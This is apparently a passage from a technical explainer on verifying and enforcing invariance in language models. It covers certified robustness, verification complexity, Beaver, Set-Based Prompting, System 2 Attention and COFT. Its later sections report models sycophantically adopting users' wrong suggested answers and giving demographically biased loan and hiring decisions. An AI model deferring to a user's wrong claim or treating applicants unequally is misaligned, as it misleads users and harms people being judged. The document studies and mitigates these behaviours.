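Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. It may also leave out some synonyms. If only one word changes, trying every word in the vocabulary is enough to prove or disprove invariance, without computing any bounds. Proofs are more useful when several words can change at once. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, two positions already allow 900 million combinations.

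*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) uses explicit lists of substitutes. A candidate stays on the list only if it lowers the sentence's log-likelihood under a language model by at most 5, so the changed sentence is at most about 148 times less probable than the original. The lists define the relation R exactly, although a probable sentence can still mean something different. The paper's transformer had one layer, four heads and a hidden size of 64. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) handles the much larger BERT, but its guarantee is statistical and covers a combination of BERT's answers to randomly changed sentences.

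### Trying every combination

Suppose ten words in a review can vary, and each position has five permitted words, including the original. This gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. To prove that they all get the same label, a tester can run each one and check its label against the original's. At 10,000 versions a second, which a small classifier can probably manage, this takes 16 minutes. The slow version of BuFFeT takes about as long to find the radius for one word in a six-layer classifier. But with 20 variable words, there are about 95 trillion versions, and the same computer would need about 300 years.

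If the model writes free text, the cost also depends on how the tester compares the answers. Exact equality needs only one comparison per version, but a test of whether two answers are close enough usually isn't transitive, so every pair needs its own comparison:

9,765,625 × 9,765,624 / 2 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹³

Comparing every pair of answers doesn't change the number of model runs, but it takes a year and a half at a million comparisons a second. If a language model judges 1,000 pairs a second, it takes 1,500 years. Repeated answers reduce the work. If the model gave only 1,000 different answers to the 9.8 million versions, 499,500 comparisons would be enough.

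### Adding the second run

Proving invariance for every possible review, rather than for variants of one review, requires two copies of the network, as does proving fairness over all applicants. The second copy only doubles the time needed to propagate linear bounds, but it squares the number of ReLU cases that an exact solver may have to consider.

Tracking the difference between the two runs gives tighter bounds here too, as it does for small decision networks. For the products in attention, a verifier can use the identity

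q′k′ − qk = q′(k′ − k) + k(q′ − q)

where q and k come from the first run and q′ and k′ from the second. Suppose all four numbers lie between −2 and 2, and the queries and the keys each differ by at most 0.1 between runs. The products can then differ by at most 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. With separate ranges, each product could lie anywhere between −4 and 4, so the verifier would have to allow for a difference of 8.

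RaVeN is one verifier that tracks differences between runs. Boetius and Leue mention another specialised technique, the Interleaving Twin Encoding, and write that their own more general approach doesn't remove the need for such methods. Tracking differences would help less in a deep transformer. In the example, a difference of 0.1 grew to 0.4 in a single product, and each score is a sum of many products. Later layers would start from this larger difference.

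A requirement that covers all reviews also needs stricter synonym lists. "Inexpensive" and "shoddy" can both be synonyms of "cheap". If swapping synonyms must never change any review's label, the classifier has to give the same label to "an inexpensive hotel", "a cheap hotel" and "a shoddy hotel".

### What is hard in principle

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-hard problem, no such method exists unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. Shi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exact robustness verification is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network. Ataei studied the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum of the outputs of a single attention head with fixed weights.

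| What is being verified | What may vary | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | The input, within a continuous region | NP-hard |
| One attention head | Two words, one of which supplies the query, with every number in its own range | NP-hard |
| One attention head | The other words, with the query fixed | Polynomial time |
| One attention head | Every word, each chosen from a list | Polynomial time |

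For the second row, Ataei considers heads in which the score between the two words can vary by a total of 1.12 to 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the output of these heads to within 0.5% of its range. Both results assume that each number varies independently within its own range. If the embeddings instead vary within balls, the complexity is unknown when there are more words or when the values vary too.

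Softmax is present in all three rows about attention, so it isn't what makes the problem hard. With a fixed query, there is a simple way around the division. Let hⱼ be the contribution of word j's value to the quantity being bounded. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^{sⱼ}(hⱼ − λ) > 0

Each term depends on only one word, so the verifier can choose the worst candidate at each position separately. It then adjusts λ until the largest possible sum is 0. If the word that supplies the query can also vary, the verifier repeats this for each candidate for that word. With five candidates at each of ten positions, it needs at most 250 scores instead of 9.8 million runs.

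This shortcut doesn't extend to a whole transformer. After the first layer, each position may contain information about all ten choices, so it can have up to 9.8 million different embeddings. A single feed-forward layer makes the problem NP-hard again, even when the allowed words are listed. Suppose there are two allowed words at each position, one standing for "true" and the other for "false". Attention can collect all the choices at one position. The feed-forward layer can then have one ReLU for each clause of a logical formula. Each ReLU outputs 1 if the choices violate its clause and 0 otherwise. If the label changes only when all these outputs are 0, any version of the text that changes the label gives a solution to the formula, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-hard.

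NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every network, but trained networks may be much easier, since a review classifier, for example, isn't trained to solve logical formulas. Ataei shows that a bound needing little compute is almost exact when a head clearly attends to one word over the others. On GPT-2 small, a method needing more compute gave tighter bounds than linear propagation for every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When the query could vary, this method took a median of 22 seconds per head on 5 tokens and 382 seconds on 13. These bounds cover each head separately, so they don't prove anything about GPT-2's output.

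### Text that feeds back into the model

A classifier produces one label, but each token that a language model writes becomes part of its next input. At temperature 0, with deterministic software, proving that the text stays the same doesn't have to be exponentially harder than proving that a label does. To prove that all permitted prompts lead to the same 50-token answer, a verifier can assume that the tokens so far have matched and prove that the next one will too. This takes 50 proofs, each showing that the chosen token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. If one of these proofs fails, the verifier may have to follow several different texts and decide whether they mean the same thing.

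When the model samples its answers, there are too many possible texts to check. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, deal with this by fixing the prompt and exploring the most likely answers first. Beaver, which the second *Lumos* privacy test used, works like this:

1. Start with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1 and is unresolved.
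2. Pick the most probable unresolved text.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the extended texts to the unresolved ones.
4. If it is complete, use a fixed program to check whether it meets the requirement.
5. Add up the probabilities of the answers that passed to get a lower bound on the probability of a satisfactory answer. Add the probability of everything unresolved to get an upper bound.

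The bounds are valid no matter when the tester stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. With Beaver, they proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as with a sampling method on the same budget. The current version of Beaver accepts any deterministic check of a complete answer, so a violation no longer has to be detectable partway through. The check can be a language model, but the guarantee then covers only that model's verdicts.

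A tester could use Beaver to check a relational specification by running it on both prompts in a pair. Suppose it bounds the probability that a model approves a loan at 58–63% for a man and 52–56% for an otherwise identical woman. The man's advantage is then between 2 and 11 percentage points, with no sampling error. Because both prompts are fixed, the second run only doubles the work. Covering the 9.8 million synonym combinations would take 9.8 million runs.

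Long answers are harder. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, no 200-token answer can have a probability above 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, so it would take at least 700 million complete answers to make up half the total probability. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and use Beaver only on the answer that follows, so the overall result is again statistical. They also describe a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues that gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful content, so it can prove that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe.

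### The distance to deployed models

The largest transformer that these studies verified from input to output has six layers and roughly 9 million weights, excluding its word embeddings. A 70-billion-parameter model is more than 7,000 times as large. Beaver can handle a model of that size because it runs the model on one prompt at a time and doesn't have to bound the model's behaviour over a set of prompts.

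Loose bounds may be a bigger obstacle to larger proofs than computing time. Going from three layers to six made the slow version of BuFFeT take about ten times as long. If every further doubling did the same, an 80-layer classifier of the same width would take seven or eight weeks per word, which is slow but possible. But in the Yelp experiments by Shi and colleagues, adding two layers reduced the certified radius from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. Improving the radius by a factor of 3.6 doesn't make up for the loss from dozens more layers.

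None of the hardness results rules out better tools for trained models, or models that developers train to be easier to verify. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* used its bounds during training as well as testing. Developers can also narrow the requirement. If a bank uses a fixed loan prompt with a short list of options for each detail, they can try every combination on a model of any size. Ten details with five options each produce 9.8 million prompts, which would cost about $1,000 to run at 100 tokens per prompt and $1 per million tokens. Each additional detail with five options multiplies the cost by five, so 15 details would cost about $3 million and 20 almost $10 billion. No one could list every way a user might reword a question or hint at an opinion.

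## Making invariance hold by rewriting the prompt or pooling answers

A developer can get invariance from a model of any size, without proving anything about it, by controlling what it reads. Let c be a program that maps all equivalent prompts to one standard form, and let f be the model. If x and x′ are equivalent, then c(x) = c(x′), so

f(c(x)) = f(c(x′))

whatever f does. This is canonicalization. The model receives the same text both times, so even sampled answers have the same distribution. The argument still holds if the developer replaces the model next month.

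For example, a program can sort the options of a multiple-choice question alphabetically, so the user's order has no effect. Leaving gender out of a loan prompt works the same way.

The difficulty is now in designing c. The guarantee fails for any two equivalent prompts that c gives different forms, and no model can distinguish two prompts that c gives the same form, even when they need different answers. Sharing a form is also transitive, so a program that merges every prompt with its near neighbours ends up merging whole chains of prompts.

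Even a correct c can make a bias permanent. Suppose a model compares three equally good job applicants and has a 50% chance of picking whoever is listed first and a 25% chance of picking each of the others. If a program sorts the applicants by surname and Abbott comes first, Abbott has a 50% chance with every employer who uses the system. If the program shuffles them instead, each applicant has a one in three chance. Shuffling also makes the distribution of answers independent of the employer's original order, although two runs may pick different people.

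### Removing the order of answer options

Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, removes the order instead of choosing one. A transformer gets information about order from two places. Each token carries a position number, and a mask lets each token read only the tokens before it. The method changes both:

1. Number the tokens of every option from the same starting position.
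2. Stop the tokens in one option from reading any other option.
3. Let the text after the options read all of them, and continue its numbering from the end of the longest option.

The table applies this to the question "Which drink is hot?" with the options "iced tea" and "black filter coffee", counting each word as one token.

| Words | Usual positions | New positions | What they can read under the method |
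|---|---|---|---|
| Which drink is hot | 1–4 | 1–4 | Earlier words of the question |
| iced tea | 5–6 | 5–6 | The question and earlier words of this option |
| black filter coffee | 7–9 | 5–7 | The question and earlier words of this option |
| Answer | 10 | 8 | Everything before it |

If the user lists the coffee first, every word keeps its new position and attends to the same words as before. Attention adds up contributions from those words, and their order doesn't change the sum. The numbers for each word are therefore the same after the first layer and, by the same reasoning, after every later layer.

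That proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *Set-LLM* (2025), Egressy and Stühmer made similar changes to five small models and found that rounding could still let the order affect the result. They trained the models with 16-bit numbers but had to switch to 32-bit numbers for testing, after which they saw no more inconsistencies.

The options also can't be labeled with letters or numbers, because a "B" in front of an option reveals its original position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead put each option in quotation marks and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. When they restored the numbers for part of MMLU, accuracy improved but the guarantee no longer held.

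Set-Based Prompting can lower accuracy because the models never saw such inputs in training. On a set of common-sense questions, the researchers also ran each model normally, once with the original order and once with the reverse. With Set-Based Prompting, every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored between the share of questions it got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. Llama 3 8B scored below both. This test is lenient, because a method can pass it and still do worse than either order alone. On MMLU, the researchers compared the method with all 24 orders. The Llama 2 models did about as well as with a typical order or better, but Llama 3 did as badly as with its worst order.

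Training can recover the lost accuracy. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the new format. Both versions then answered more of the common-sense questions correctly, though these weren't in the training data, than they had previously got right in at least one of two orders. However, practice on multiple-choice questions might have raised their ordinary scores too. Training the model only to make the right option more probable lowered accuracy. The improvement came from training it to prefer the right option to the best wrong one by a set margin.

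The same method can remove information about the order of documents in a long prompt. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid a fact in one of ten documents, the models retrieved it most reliably when the documents were in a few parallel groups rather than each on its own. Order still matters within or between the groups, so the most accurate version wasn't fully invariant.

### Using a model to delete the opinion

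Finding an opinion in free text is much harder than sorting a list. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, gave this job to a language model. Their method has two steps:

1. Ask the model to copy out the parts of the user's message that aren't opinion, and to state the question separately.
2. Discard the original message and have the model answer from the rewritten text.

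They tested Llama 2 70B on 200 factual questions from the suggested-answer test by Sharma and colleagues.

| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original message | 62.8% |
| The original message and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| The original message and the rewritten text | 74.5% |
| Only the rewritten text | 80.3% |
| The question as it was before anyone added an opinion | 82.0% |

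Deleting the opinion worked better than asking the model to ignore it. With the instruction alone, the model was right 38% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling later models not to be sycophantic still left most of the sycophancy in place and made some models worse. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best but remained partly sycophantic.

Weston and Sukhbaatar also had the model comment on arguments that the user liked or disliked. Out of 5, its comments scored 2.23 for objectivity with the original message, 3.0 with a message that never included an opinion, and 3.82 with the rewritten message. Removing the opinion can't by itself explain a score above 3.0. The researchers suggest that the rewriting also toned down the argument, which was the text the user wanted assessed. Their measure gives the highest score to comments with neutral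 sentiment, so an assistant that neither praised nor criticized any argument would score 5.

### What the rewriter has to guarantee

System 2 Attention would be exactly invariant if the rewriter produced the same text with and without the opinion. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and suggests Johnny Depp. The rewriter removed the suggestion, but it also shortened the question to ask only who performs with Dogstar. Nothing ensures that it would shorten the question in the same way if the user had suggested no one. The rewriter also sampled its text at a temperature of 0.6, so the same message could produce two different versions.

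The relational specification now applies to the rewriter, which is itself a language model reading the user's opinion. If the rewriter leaves the opinion in 5% of messages and the answering model adopts it in 60% of those, 3% of answers still follow the user. More generally, the total variation distance between the final answers in the two arms can't exceed the distance between the rewritten texts. If rewriting and answering both run at temperature 0 on deterministic software, a tester can run prompt pairs through the rewriter alone. Identical texts guarantee identical answers, so only pairs whose texts differ need a full test to see whether their answers differ too.

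He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tested the method on five newer models. For each model they kept only the questions it answered correctly when there was no added text. They then added a user's claim, a passage of information, or both. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| | Original prompt | System 2 Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the user's wrong claim | 24.5% | 9.3% |
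| Uses a passage that supports a different answer | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Answers correctly when the user suggests the right answer | 97.3% | 92.9% |

The last row directly tests the rewriting. The model had answered all of these questions correctly on its own, so a rewriter that restored the plain question would have left accuracy at 100%. With the method, the model got 7.1% of them wrong, even though the user's suggestion was right.

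The second row suggests that the rewriter deletes useful context along with the opinions. On all five models, rewriting reduced the use of passages more than it reduced the following of wrong claims. But the researchers had made these passages false, by replacing the right answer in a real passage or adding a note in favour of a wrong option. Dropping a false passage may help a user who wants the truth. But if a user pastes in a company's new holiday policy and asks about it, dropping the policy would harm them, because the model has no other way to know what changed.

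He and colleagues propose reducing the model's attention to the user's claim and increasing its attention to the passage, without deleting either. On the same model, this lowered the share of wrong claims it followed to 6.0% and raised its use of passages to 60.2%. The claim still has some influence, so the method doesn't guarantee invariance. When they blocked attention to the claim completely, the model followed only 1.9% of wrong claims, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.8% to 92.9%.

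### Pooling every version of a prompt

A developer can also leave the prompt alone and combine the answers to all its equivalents. Let G be a set of changes such as all the ways to reorder a list. The pooled probability of answer y is

p̄(y | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(y | g(x))

where the sum runs over every g in G. If the user starts from a different order, the same terms appear in a different sequence, so the total stays the same. This requires G to be complete, meaning that making one of its changes after another gives a change that is also in G, and that every change can be undone by one in G.

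Suppose a model has to choose the best of three essays, by Ann, Ben and Cal. It chooses Ben's essay if it comes immediately before Ann's, and Ann's otherwise.

| Order | Choice |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | Ann |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | Ann |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | Ann |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | Ann |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | Ben |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | Ben |

A vote over all six orders gives Ann a 4–2 win, whichever order the user typed. To save time, a developer might use only the three rotations of the user's order, moving the first essay to the end each time. If the user typed Ann, Ben, Cal, the rotations are the first three rows, and Ann wins 3–0. If the user typed Ann, Cal, Ben, the rotations are the last three rows, and Ben wins 2–1. The rotation vote is therefore not invariant, as Egressy and Stühmer also point out.

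Voting over three orders drawn at random gives Ann a 20 in 27 chance of winning, or about 74%. That chance is the same for every user, but two users would still get different winners 38% of the time, compared with 44% if each ran the model once on a random order. With 15 random orders, this falls to 16%.

Egressy and Stühmer compared voting against their modified model, which needs one run. The table shows Gemma 2B's accuracy after fine-tuning on each dataset.

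| Dataset | Options | One run, average over orders | Right in every order | Vote over orders | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 84.0% | 77.3% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| SIQA | 3 | 74.3% | 64.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 77.9% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 80.2% |

With two options, voting shouldn't be expected to improve accuracy. If the order changes the answer, the vote is tied 1–1. Egressy and Stühmer broke ties at random, which gives the right answer half the time. Averaging the probabilities instead of the votes would avoid most ties. For CommonsenseQA, they used only 24 of the 120 possible orders, so the vote might not be the same for the other 96.

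### Voting over rephrasings

There is no complete list of ways to rephrase a question, so a developer must have a model write a few. Unlike random orders, these rephrasings depend on the user's original wording. For example, 60% of the rephrasings of one user's question might lead to "yes", but only 45% of the rephrasings of another user's equivalent question.

| Rephrasings in the vote | First user gets "yes" | Second user gets "yes" | Difference |
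|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 3 | 65% | 43% | 22 points |
| 25 | 85% | 31% | 54 points |

Voting makes each user's answer more repeatable, but here it also makes the wording matter more. With enough votes, the first user almost always gets "yes" and the second "no". Averaging the probabilities would keep the difference at about 15 points. Voting helps when both questions have the same majority answer, because both users then get that answer more often.

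### Combining a prompt with its masked version

Votes don't work well for long answers, since few of them match. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, pool the model's predictions one token at a time instead. COFT, short for Chain of Fair Thought, aims to reduce the effect of attributes such as race and gender, and works with a model as it is. It goes as follows:

1. Replace the words that reveal the attribute with neutral placeholder tokens, and keep the original prompt too.
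2. At each step, run the model on both prompts with the answer so far, and get two sets of scores, z for the original and z̃ for the masked prompt.
3. Blend them into (1 − λ)z + λz̃, and turn the result into probabilities.
4. Keep only the tokens whose probability is at least τ under both the blend and the masked prompt.
5. Draw the next token from the blend, restricted to these candidates, and add it to both runs. If there are no candidates, take the most probable token in the blend.

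Blending shrinks the gap between two groups but doesn't close it. Suppose a model approves a loan 80% of the time for a man, 50% for a woman and 70% when the prompt masks gender. With λ = 0.6, close to the value Fayyazi and colleagues chose, the blended rates are 74% and 62%. If λ were 1, only the masked prompt would count, and COFT would reduce to canonicalization.

The masked prompts may also differ in length, because COFT keeps the two runs aligned by using one placeholder for each token of the original words. A two-token description of race therefore leaves a prompt one token longer than a one-token description does. Masking also requires the developer or a detection program to find every revealing word.

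The guarantee for step 4 comes from conformal prediction, a general way to build sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The developer takes calibration texts, which the model hasn't been tuned on, and records the lower of the two probabilities for each actual next token. For a target of 90%, the developer sets τ low enough that about 90% of these values are at least τ. If new texts are exchangeable with the calibration texts, which roughly means that they come from the same source in the same way, the true next token will be among the candidates at least 90% of the time.

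This does not guarantee equal treatment. In the loan example, "approve" and "reject" could both be candidates for both applicants, and the man would still have the 12-point advantage. A candidate set containing the whole vocabulary would trivially satisfy the 90% guarantee. The 90% is also an average over texts, so it could be 99% for prompts about one group and 81% for equally common prompts about another. The "true" token is only the one that came next in the text, which may itself be biased.

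The guarantee applies to one step at a time. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest adding up the error rates to cover a whole answer, but with a 10% error rate per step, this gives no guarantee after ten tokens. A 90% guarantee for the 256-token answers in their experiments would require an error rate of about 0.04% per step, which would let in many more candidates.

COFT reduced measured bias. On Llama 2 13B, biased decisions on the BBQ benchmark fell from 27% to 14%, and the gap between groups in a hiring dataset fell from 18.4 to 11.8 points. Accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell by at most 0.4 points. The blending, which has no conformal guarantee, contributed more than the filter. The average score on six bias datasets (lower is better) was 0.171 with only the filter, 0.149 with only the blending and 0.129 with both.

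### Extra runs and deleted context

Exact pooling over every ordering takes 24 runs for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten documents. Set-Based Prompting handles either case in one run, with slightly less computation than usual, but it requires access to the model's internal code. System 2 Attention works through an ordinary chat interface but adds a second run, which takes a lot of computation if the rewriter has to copy out a long document. COFT runs the model twice for every token. With efficient batching, this slowed Llama 2 13B by only about 10%, but the developer needs the model's scores for every possible token.

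Rewriting can also delete context that matters. If a rewriter removes "I have kidney disease" from a question about painkillers, patients with kidney disease get the same advice as everyone else, and no test of invariance detects the mistake. A developer can look for such mistakes without running the main model by checking that the questions with and without the kidney disease still differ after rewriting.
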